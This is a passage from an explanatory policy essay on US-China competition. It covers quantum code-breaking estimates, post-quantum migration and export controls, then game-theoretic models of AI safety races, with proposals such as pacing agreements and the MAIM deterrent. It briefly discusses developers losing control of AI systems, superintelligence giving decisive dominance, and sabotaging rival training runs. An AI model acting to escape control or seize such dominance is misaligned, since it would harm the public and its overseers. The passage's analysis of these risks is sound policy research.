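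A team at the University of Science and Technology of China got below the threshold with the same code in December 2025, about a year after Google published. Its error fell by a factor of only 1.4 at each step, so its machine would need a far larger grid than Google's. A year is still a short lag for a country that couldn't freely buy American equipment.

*Quantum Horizon* (2026) lists 48 logical qubits on Quantinuum's Helios machine and up to 96 in a system built by Harvard, MIT and the company QuEra. These counts aren't directly comparable, because a lightly protected logical qubit can fail thousands of times as often as a heavily protected one. The Energy Department therefore also requires hundreds of millions of reliable operations, which lets us compare its science machine with a code-breaker. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush and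 colleagues (2026) estimate that breaking a 256-bit elliptic-curve code takes at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the most demanding basic step in such programs. A machine that won the department's first prize could run for about long enough but would have only a twelfth of the qubits.

### Why code-breaking looks cheaper every year

In 2012 the standard estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was about a billion physical qubits. Gidney and Ekerå (2019) cut this to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*. Craig Gidney, who works at Google, then reduced it to under a million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (2025). Other papers have since reached lower estimates by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses codes that pack logical qubits more tightly, and *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*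 (2026) uses a kind of superconducting qubit designed to resist one of the two main types of error.

| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubits × hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | 160 million |
| Gidney 2025 | Under 1 million | About 5 days | 120 million |
| Pinnacle, smallest machine | Under 100,000 | About a month | 73 million |
| Pinnacle, larger machine | 1 million | 8 hours | 8 million |
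| Cat qubits | 23,000 | 3.14 days | 1.7 million |

The number of qubits needed fell twentyfold between 2019 and 2025, but Gidney's second machine runs fifteen times as long, so the total work, shown in the last column, fell by only a quarter. That is still a gain, since nobody can build 20 million qubits and a spy can wait five days for the result. The 2026 estimates are much lower but rest on riskier assumptions. Babbush and colleagues point out that Pinnacle connects each qubit to ten others, some of them far away on the chip, and uses codes that nobody has simulated extensively. They consider it more feasible to break elliptic-curve codes with half a million ordinary qubits, each connected to four neighbours. The cat-qubit estimate assumes that one type of error never happens, and it rises to 45,000 qubits under a less favourable assumption.

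We can convert the fall from 20 million qubits to one million into years with the same formula we used for compute. The largest machines have about 1,200 physical qubits. If that number doubled every year, which is only an assumption, it would reach one million in just under ten years and 20 million in 14. Gidney's paper would then have brought the date forward by more than four years, while a subsidy that doubled the size of every machine overnight would bring it forward by one.

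State rivalry had little visible part in that paper. The number of logical qubits fell from about 6,190 to 1,399, mainly through a method for approximate arithmetic that three French researchers, Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, had published in 2024. Their original version needed far too many operations, and Gidney cut them more than a hundredfold. The drop in logical qubits accounts for a factor of about 4.4 in the twentyfold fall. Most of the remaining factor of about 4.5 came from earlier Google papers on storing logical qubits compactly and preparing their most demanding operations with fewer resources. All of these researchers published openly.

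States did help earlier. American intelligence agencies began funding quantum computing soon after Shor's discovery, and they supported the Californian group that Google hired in 2014 to start building quantum hardware. Ekerå worked for both a university and the Swedish armed forces' encryption authority. A government that has to protect its own messages has a reason to publish what resources an attack would require, whoever its rivals are.

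The openness may be ending. In March 2026 Babbush and colleagues withheld the circuits behind their elliptic-curve estimate and instead published a zero-knowledge proof, which lets others check that the circuits exist and have the stated size without seeing them. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that another group openly published a construction needing similar resources in June. Withholding the details therefore gained about three months. By late July someone had submitted a circuit that scored more than 50% better than the reference design, though the two counts follow different conventions.

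It is very unlikely that any state already has a secret code-breaking quantum computer. The boldest estimate, for a Caltech design listed in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026), is that one would need about 10,000 physical qubits, each made from an atom. More trusted estimates run to hundreds of thousands, and the best public machines have about 1,200. A secret programme would have to be years ahead of every company while hiring from the same few laboratories. But a machine of 10,000 qubits would be much easier to hide than one of 20 million, so secrecy becomes more of a worry as the estimates fall.

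### Changing the codes

States can reduce this danger on their own by adopting post-quantum encryption, which runs on ordinary computers and relies on problems that no known quantum method can solve quickly. The US standards agency NIST opened an international competition for post-quantum algorithms in 2016 and published the first three standards in August 2024. European researchers did much of the winning work.

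The timing matters because a spy can record messages now and decrypt them later. A simple rule, due to the mathematician Michele Mosca, is that a state is already late if

years the data must stay secret + years needed to change codes > years until the machine exists.

Suppose a rival records an embassy message sent in 2030 that should stay secret for 25 years. The embassy changes its codes in 2031, and in 2035 the rival gets a quantum computer that can break the old ones. The rival can then read the message 20 years too soon, and the embassy can't prevent this once the message has been recorded.

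President Trump said the second of his June orders requires federal agencies to change their encryption by 2031, Public TV reported. He called the new methods "quantum cryptography", but that term usually refers to exchanging keys using single particles of light. Under separate rules, new commercial products for American national security systems must support the new methods from 2027, and by 2030 agencies must phase out older equipment that can't. These dates will be hard to meet. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported in October that none of 24 major agencies had fully prepared. They lacked cryptography experts, inventories of what they had to replace and plans for testing the new methods.

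Moving to post-quantum encryption also weakens the motive for a secret race. A code-breaking quantum computer can't read messages from systems that have switched, so being first to build one matters less as more systems switch, whether or not a rival admits to having a programme. This works even if states don't trust each other or inspect each other's laboratories. China opened its own call for post-quantum algorithms in February 2025, so companies selling in both markets may have to pay to support two sets of standards. Both countries' messages can still be safe under separate standards.

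### Controls on a small field

The United States put the Chinese company QuantumCTek on its Entity List in November 2021, which cut it off from key American technology, according to a timeline by MERICS, a German research institute on China. In September 2024 the Commerce Department also restricted exports of quantum computers and the refrigerators that keep superconducting chips close to absolute zero. Several allies, including Britain, France and Canada, had adopted similar limits. The limits start at 34 qubits for the most accurate machines, a choice that puzzled many physicists. Simulating 34 qubits exactly requires storing 2^34 numbers, or about 275 gigabytes, which a large ordinary server can hold, so the rule covers machines that have no practical advantage yet.

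Critics worry that such rules will harm a small field by dividing it. The June 2026 order suggests more are coming, since it directs officials to align export controls with allies and proposes a larger FBI-led team against quantum espionage. But it also calls for more joint research and movement of people among "like-minded countries". American money already reaches these countries, as seven of the 15 companies on DARPA's current list come from Australia, Canada, Britain or France. So far the division is between China and the American alliance, which has most of the leading companies.

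Open publication limits the loss to the frontier but doesn't remove it. The Chinese team that got below the error threshold published in an American journal, where Google's engineers could read how it had dealt with a particular source of errors. Research is still easier to share between the two countries than refrigerators for quantum computers, which Chinese companies have begun to make themselves. The controls may therefore have delayed China's hardware work and given it a reason to replace its suppliers, as happened with chips, but nobody has measured either effect.

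The loss would be greater if Chinese groups stopped publishing their research, just as the owners of China's best supercomputers stopped submitting results to the TOP500 list. American officials would lose a source of ideas and their best means of judging how soon they must finish switching to encryption that quantum computers can't break.

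## Why a race can lead states to take safety risks

If careful work takes longer, a government with a rival may accept a safety risk that it would otherwise refuse. This can happen even with a technology whose failure would harm every country, because the first state to build it gets most of the benefit. Examples of such failures are an engineered pathogen escaping from a laboratory and developers losing control of an AI system. A state can change its codes to protect itself from a rival's code-breaking machine, but it has no similar defence against these failures.

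Economists and political scientists study this choice with game theory, which works out what each side would do given what it expects the other to do. Their models cover pace as well as safety, because in most of them a state moves faster by taking fewer precautions.

### A game with two states

Suppose two equally capable states are racing to build a dangerous technology. Each values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a safe win by its rival at 1 − e, where e is its enmity, or how much worse it considers the rival's win than its own. A state doesn't mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

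Each state can be careful or cut safety. If both make the same choice, each wins with probability 1/2, while a state that cuts safety alone wins with probability 3/4. A careful winner never causes a disaster, and a winner that cut safety causes one with probability p = 0.2. A state's expected payoff is

chance of winning × chance its own technology is safe + chance of losing × chance the rival's is safe × (1 − e).

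With e = 0.3, for example, a state that cuts safety alone gets 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1 × 0.7 = 0.775.

| Choices | Payoff | With e = 1 | With e = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 0.5 + 0.5(1 − e) | 0.5 | 0.85 |
| Both cut safety | 0.4 + 0.4(1 − e) | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| The state cuts safety alone | 0.6 + 0.25(1 − e) | 0.6 | 0.775 |
| The state is careful alone | 0.25 + 0.6(1 − e) | 0.25 | 0.67 |

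With e = 1, a state does better by cutting safety whatever its rival does. It gets 0.6 instead of 0.5 if the rival is careful, and 0.4 instead of 0.25 if the rival also cuts safety. Both states therefore cut safety and get 0.4 each, though each would have got 0.5 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%, and neither state is more likely to win.

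With e = 0.3, a state does best to match its rival. Being careful is better if the rival is careful (0.85 versus 0.775), and cutting safety is slightly better if the rival cuts it (0.68 versus 0.67), so mutual care and mutual cutting are both stable. A state should be careful if it thinks there is at least a 12% chance that its rival will be. That threshold rises to 67% at e = 0.5, and above e = 0.6 a state does better by cutting safety even if it is certain that its rival will be careful.

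These numbers are only an illustration, and the risk of disaster (p) matters as much as enmity (e) does. With e = 1, mutual care becomes stable once p exceeds 1/3. Once p exceeds 1/2, a state should be careful even if its rival isn't. The dilemma therefore arises at moderate risks, which are serious enough to regret afterwards but too small to deter either side.

### Knowing how close the rival is

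The payoffs in this game come from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model of an AI race. In that model, each team can choose any safety level s between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. Capabilities are random numbers between 0 and μ, so capability matters more than risk-taking when μ is large.

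Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level s. To overtake, the follower must set its safety slightly below s − Δ. It then gets about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. The follower does better by overtaking whenever s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader lowers its safety to Δ/e to prevent this. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety level is 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%.

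The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster when μ = 2:

| Case | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Lower enmity between teams reduces the danger, and extra teams usually increase it. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know where they stand in the race. A team that doesn't know can't tell whether cutting safety would let it win, so it hesitates to do so.

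That result depends on the highest score always winning. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so that

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × lead)),

where the lead is a state's score minus its rival's, and m is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and 99% if m = 50. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, publishing both states' capabilities makes the race riskier than keeping them private only if m is above about 6. In a less decisive race, openness makes things safer. States that turn out to be far apart compete less, and states that turn out to be close gain less by cutting corners.

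Emery-Xu and colleagues apply this to the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists still published important results on fission. By 1942 American planners could forecast fairly well how long the work would take. Spending rose sharply, and the United States later tested a bomb even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. The example is only partly convincing. Teller's colleagues had calculated that ignition was very improbable, and Germany had surrendered two months before the test, so fear of a German bomb can't explain why the test went ahead then.

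The race for long-range missiles is a better example of how secrecy can do harm. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", apparently hoping that the Americans would give up. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 the Americans learned that the Soviet Union had only four missiles to their 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The danger in this race came more from the size of the arsenals than from the careless engineering that the model describes.

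The loser of a race can also cause a disaster, as when a Soviet biological weapons laboratory released anthrax over Sverdlovsk. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that states take fewer precautions when the loser's work is dangerous too. If the loser's work accounts for half of the danger and enmity is 1, states that don't know their own capabilities may choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's work were dangerous. Precautions slow a state down, but how much it benefits from them depends partly on what the other state does.

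*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when a state that is behind would use a technology before learning how to make it safe. If enmity is moderate or the state isn't very capable, it waits at least until it has caught up. In the model, a wider gap between the rivals lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. The wide American lead that Aschenbrenner wants would therefore be safer only if China did not see an American victory as almost as bad as a disaster.

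### When rivals can respond

States in the models by Armstrong and Emery-Xu choose their safety level once, so a careful state can't respond to a rival that cheats. In the model in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change speed at any time. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Safety research in the model advances at a fixed speed g, slower than the companies' top speed of 1. There is no danger while the leading company's capability stays within the level that safety research has made safe. Once it exceeds that level, a disaster can happen at any moment and would end both companies' profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

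In the simplest version, the danger beyond the safe level is a constant λ. If both companies slow to the speed of safety research, each gives up growth of only (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival has slowed down too. A leader that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. This produces three ranges:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the companies can't sustain restraint.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last.
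- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last, but a leader would do better to slow down than to race regardless.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster progress in safety can therefore make restraint easier to sustain even when the technology is no less dangerous, because states give up less by waiting for safety to catch up.

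Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a company can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, so a company that breaks the arrangement can build a lead before its rival finds out. How long capabilities can stay hidden without the arrangement failing depends on the danger. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the limit is 0.61 periods at λ = 0.9 and 0.09 periods at λ = 0.6, where a period is the time a racing company needs to gain one unit of capability.

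Information plays a different role in the two models, which is why this seems to contradict the finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that information is dangerous. Armstrong's teams learn how close the race is and can respond only by adjusting their own safety, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn whether the other side has kept its word and can respond if it hasn't. The extent of secrecy is therefore a problem for the United States and China. China has unlisted supercomputers, and American laboratories use new models internally before they release them.

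### How much time a race might save

Fudenberg and Koh measure time in abstract units, but Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates it in months for three competing laboratories. He studies the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his model, racing laboratories get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule, chosen for their joint benefit, set the share of compute that all three spent on making AI more capable, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%. The extra time helps because safety knowledge accumulates. In the model, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by about 64%.

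The 51-month difference is about ten times the five-month delay or speed-up that the earlier formula gave for a one-off doubling of compute. But the 18 months and the 75% are assumptions Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then adjusted the strength of competition until the laboratories in the model chose to put half their compute into capability research. The model is therefore not evidence that laboratories will race at this speed.

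The common rule would also be far stricter than it sounds. In the model, compute doubles every six months, so halving the share used for capability research extends the period only from 18 to 22 months. By Gan's formula, extending it to 69 months would require cutting that share from 50% to about 0.06%, which would nearly stop capability research.

Gan separates two reasons why the laboratories race. A laboratory that goes faster has a better chance of winning the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the extra danger it creates. The contest for the prize accounts for 65% of the extra probability of catastrophe, averaged over the two orders in which he can remove these causes. That share falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%.

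In this model, safety rules that don't limit speed reduce the risk less than rules that do. If every laboratory had to spend a quarter of its compute on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. A laboratory that slows down alone also achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly. But if all the laboratories published every discovery immediately, they would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule, because none could get ahead. States would have to share discoveries with their rivals to do this, which export controls and secrecy are meant to prevent.

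### When disaster is worse than losing

All these models give states or companies some reason to hold back, but critics of a ban on superintelligence argue that a state's own interest always favours racing. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. The two-state game treated a rival's victory as no worse than disaster, while Roussel and colleagues allow disaster to be much worse.

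Each of their two states can race, which carries a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause to make its AI completely safe. A state that pauses can still win later. Suppose a state sets the difference between winning and losing at 1 and places catastrophe a distance C below losing. At C = 3, for example, catastrophe is three times as far below losing as winning is above it. The formulas in the paper then give the lowest C at which a state should pause:

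| Position of the state | It pauses if the rival pauses | It pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to its rival; racing alone wins 82% of the time | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 |
| Equal to its rival; racing alone wins 68% of the time | C ≥ 0.8 | C ≥ 2.2 |
| Leader, which wins 88% of the time if both choose alike | Any C | C ≥ 1.4 |
| Laggard, which wins 12% of the time if both choose alike | C ≥ 3.6 | C ≥ 16.4 |

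For the equal states in the first row, a C between 1.6 and 8.9 again makes the outcome depend on whether each state trusts the other to pause. At C = 2, a clear leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the laggard races even if the leader pauses, because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can be in each state's own interest, though they accept that the conditions for one currently look limited. They think the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite expert statements, new government safety institutes and polls. In one 2023 poll, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. This evidence is indirect, because their model depends on what the American and Chinese governments believe. Opinion polls in the United States are little help in judging Beijing's views, and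 a government can set up a safety institute without believing that a catastrophe would be worse than losing the race.

The 15% risk is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. Two of its seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to ban superintelligence until it is safe. The paper's main logical point doesn't depend on the 15%, however. Whether racing serves a state's interest depends on how bad the state thinks catastrophe would be, so the existence of a rival isn't enough to show that it does.

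### An experiment with 471 people

These models assume that states calculate. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. They recruited 471 people online; 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338. Participants played in pairs, with each person acting as a company developing a technology.

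In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units of game money, and a tie split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

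Under these rules, a player could gain a lot from a few unsafe choices. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, counting only the prize, two players who are always safe expect 50 units each. A player who makes one unsafe choice against an always-safe rival wins the race but has a 10% risk of losing the prize, and so expects 90 units. If both players are always unsafe, each expects only 5.

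Neither of Fernández Domingos and Han's two preregistered predictions held. People chose unsafe development about as often with a maximum risk of 90% as with 60%, and their general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices. The group with a maximum risk of 10%, which the researchers added later, chose unsafe development more often than the others. One figure caption in the paper gives the opposite result, but the tables consistently show this one.

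The finding in the paper's title came from exploring the data afterwards. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their rivals. The odds that a player chose unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one. In the analysis the researchers had planned in advance, though, the estimate for the rival's last choice narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

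The experiment provides weaker evidence that falling behind makes people reckless than that people copy a rival's risk-taking. When both players had just chosen safe development, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26%, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect reversed, and players further ahead were slightly more likely to make another unsafe choice. A simpler analysis that did not separate these cases found no tendency for players who were behind to take more risks.

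The online game also differs greatly from a government's decision. About 44% of the participants came from South Africa and 11% from Poland, and they made quick choices for small sums. Governments have expert advisers and years to decide, but secrecy, elections and generals also influence their choices. A bigger difference is that a setback in the game hurt only the winner. A disaster that also struck the loser would have given both players a reason to hold back, so the experiment can't show how people weigh a shared catastrophe against defeat. The Future of Life Institute partly funded this work too.

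### States, products and prizes

Most of these models treat a state or a company as a single player. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* points out that military planners, intelligence analysts, scientists and political leaders within one government can judge the same uncertainty differently. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a party facing an election every four years may prefer quick gains to the country's long-term interest. In AI, companies own most of the machines and decide most of the precautions, so a race between two states may really be a race between five laboratories. In the formulas from *Racing to the Precipice*, increasing the number of teams from two to five raised the chance of disaster from 42% to 67%. But a government can impose one rule on all the companies in its territory, which can make them act more like a single player.

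Safety also probably does not always slow development. A commenter in *ai arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI systems need some safety to be effective in the real world. A system that ignores its instructions is dangerous and hard to sell. How much speed a state gains by cutting safety matters a great deal in the two-state game. With e = 1, a state facing a careful rival benefits from cutting safety only if doing so raises its chance of winning from 50% to more than 62.5%. If it raises the chance to less than 60%, a state should be careful whatever its rival does.

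However, much safety work has no such commercial value. A system can follow instructions every day and still fail badly in a rare situation that no customer encounters. Developers will probably pay for everyday reliability even without an agreement, but a race puts more pressure on them to shorten or skip slow tests for rare disasters.

Finally, in the static models, one side wins a single prize for good. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that rivals could find countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also cite others who think that espionage would soon erase any lead. If these views are right, losing is less harmful than in the models, and e should be low. If the race continues after the first success, a state that cheats also has to expect retaliation in the next round, which makes restraint easier. But the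 danger continues too, because the loser may build its own version with fewer precautions.

In practice, governments act on what they believe about the prize. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. Similarly, a government that wrongly thinks the winner will dominate the world has an e close to 1 and will cut safety accordingly. That belief depends partly on the rival's behaviour, because a state has less to fear from losing to a country it expects to share the technology than to one that has promised to use it against its enemies.

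## Lead first, agree now or deter: strategies for safety coordination

A government that fears a careless race can try to coordinate with its rival on safety, which means agreeing on steps to lower a technology's risk, from warning channels to limits on development. Some American writers think the United States should first build a lead large enough to set the terms. Others would negotiate limits now, before anyone has a decisive advantage. A third proposal is for each side to deter the other by threatening to disable its most dangerous projects.

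### A lead large enough to spend

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence would make existing armies obsolete. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. Because the military advantage would be so large, he expects states to break any treaty they sign while the race is close. A wide lead, he argues, would let the United States move people and chips from capability research to safety. Once China saw that it couldn't win, the United States would offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China would accept safety rules and limits on spreading the technology.

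Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the AI company, recommends a similar course but describes a contest with no end point. Anthropic thinks tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It expects safety talks with China to go best if the United States has such a lead, and fears that in a close race companies would skip tests and governments would avoid making rules. It also points to weak safety practice in China, where only three of 13 leading laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of last year. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it would profit from the policies it recommends.

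The present lead is much smaller, at about seven months by Epoch AI's estimate. The time this leaves for safety work depends on how the follower makes progress. If Chinese laboratories could keep up the American pace on their own, they would close the gap in seven months once the Americans stopped. If they mostly copy, catching up takes longer, as in Gan's scenario, where a follower six months behind needs twelve. A policy that makes China more self-reliant therefore reduces the time for safety work that each month of lead provides, even if it lengthens the lead at first.

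The plan also assumes that China will wait for the offer. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how China would react if the United States were about to gain an overwhelming advantage. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could find and destroy a rival's nuclear weapons, China would have good reason to attack first. Aschenbrenner suggests the deal partly to prevent such an attack. But nobody could force a dominant United States to keep its promise of noninterference, and Chinese leaders would know this when deciding whether to trust it. A defender of the plan can answer that a doubtful promise is still better for China than a war, and that a tight race would be more dangerous for everyone.

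China can already make a wide American lead harder to sustain. It could restrict exports of rare earths, which are used in precision weapons. American data centres also rely on many Chinese components, according to Kyle Chan, who is quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*.

Political scientist Jeffrey Ding doubts that a short lead would matter so much. In *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his ChinAI newsletter, he argues that earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change armies and economies. That history would be a poor guide if AI rapidly sped up its own development, a possibility he mentions only briefly. Ding also questions whether a large American lead makes AI safer, and quotes *Racing to the Precipice* in support. However, the passage he quotes is about the number of teams in a race, not the size of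 the lead.

### Limits before the decisive stage

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman start from premises like Aschenbrenner's but reach the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive advantage, and governments know it, a state that is about to lose the race has a reason to start a war. A state that rushes to win may lose control of its own system. If it keeps control, a few people will hold enough power to threaten democracy at home. Winning could therefore leave a state without the security it sought. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both governments would prefer mutual restraint and mainly lack trust, as in the low-enmity version of the two-state game.

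The obvious objection to an agreement to limit AI is that one side could cheat. Aschenbrenner thinks such a limit would be fragile because a few months of secret work could win the race. He compares it to a world with no nuclear warheads, where a side that secretly built a few hundred would have a decisive advantage. Arms control in the 1980s was more stable because it left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so secretly building a few hundred more would have gained either side little.

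Supporters of early limits can answer that an agreement doesn't have to make cheating impossible. It has to satisfy

time to detect cheating + time to respond < time the cheater needs to reach a decisive capability.

Suppose inspectors take four months to find a secret programme and the other side takes two more months to restart its own. With fivefold yearly growth in compute and the rate of algorithmic progress that Whitfill and colleagues estimate, a capability that needs 100 times today's compute is 1.6 years away, so the other side would have a year to spare. A capability that needs only four times today's compute is less than six months away, so the response would come too late. A secret programme would almost certainly grow more slowly than an open one, which gives the other side somewhat more time in both examples. This is a reason to agree early, though nobody knows how far away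 a decisive capability is.

Recent proposals from the industry are more cautious. In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies called for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He proposes that AI companies admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that their governments then seek an agreement with China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels for such an agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

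Amodei only partly supports agreeing now. He thinks a global pause is "unlikely" and wants democracies to keep their lead "as large as possible", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a pause undesirable and infeasible, and repeats that talks with China should not weaken export controls. He also admits that a company that is ahead "accelerates the field", which is a problem for anyone who wants to lead in order to slow development.

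The New Indian Express objects that Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. If American laboratories worked at half speed while Chinese ones kept the old American pace, the American lead would shrink by a month every two months, and a seven-month lead would be gone after 14 months. Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two" for safety work, which is about as long as the lead Anthropic wants but much longer than the present one. Unless China depends heavily on copying, his plan needs either a much larger lead or a Chinese slowdown.

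Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that President Trump rejected the idea, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), China's Foreign Ministry dismissed calls to slow down as "fearmongering". *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) quotes the Global Times as calling Amodei's plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system".

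Leicht and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, think Beijing may change its mind as Chinese companies find signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. They add that the industry hasn't settled what it would limit, which could be a model's abilities, the computing power for research, or the share of resources that goes into new systems. American voters may be more open to limits than their president. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites a poll in which 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast.

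### Sabotage as a deterrent

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose to rely on threats. They call their idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It rests on four claims:

1. A state would see a rival's sole control of superintelligence as a threat to its survival.
2. It could discover the project in time, because large data centres are hard to hide from spies and satellites.
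3. It could disable the project by corrupting the training, hacking the power or cooling systems or, as a last resort, bombing the site.
4. Each side knows the other can do this, so neither makes an open bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the main powers are already more or less in this position. To stabilise it, they want governments to state which projects would provoke a response, build data centres far from cities and leave ordinary AI services alone. Aschenbrenner sees the same incentive to attack a rival's computers, but expects it to make the period around superintelligence one of the most unstable in history.

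The red line would be hard to define because an AI system improves over thousands of experiments, many on the same machines that serve customers, whereas a missile launch is unmistakable. If each side had a 5% chance a year of mistaking the other's ordinary research for a forbidden project, the chance of at least one false alarm within ten years would be 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). A cyberattack after a false alarm might not escalate, but an air strike on the territory of a nuclear power could start a war.

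Supporters can reply that deterrence has often worked without exact red lines, and that a state can start with small, deniable sabotage. But small sabotage would delay a rival only briefly. If a country's stock of AI computing grows 2.5-fold a year, losing a tenth of it sets the country back about six weeks (ln(1/0.9) / ln 2.5 = 0.11 years). Losing half sets it back nine months, but a raid that large would look like war. The attacker would also have to repeat the sabotage while the defender spread out its machines, buried them and kept copies of its models elsewhere.

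Attacks on one vital training run could cause a longer delay than these figures suggest, and the threat alone might persuade a government to negotiate. MAIM probably works best as a reason for both sides to agree on limits, because as a permanent arrangement it would need spies who are almost never wrong.

### Race talk and domestic rules

Even without sabotage, fear of a rival can affect safety by changing domestic rules. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Gilad Abiri describes how politicians and companies cite the race to argue against regulation. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws after supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the moratorium did not become law. Anthropic proposes a wider lead as a remedy for this pressure, while Abiri would keep the rules.

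Abiri grants that AI raises real security problems, but he rejects the three claims needed to show that deregulation would help with them. These are that deregulation would produce a lasting lead, that the abandoned rules are a serious burden, and that speed would bring more security than the lost safeguards did.

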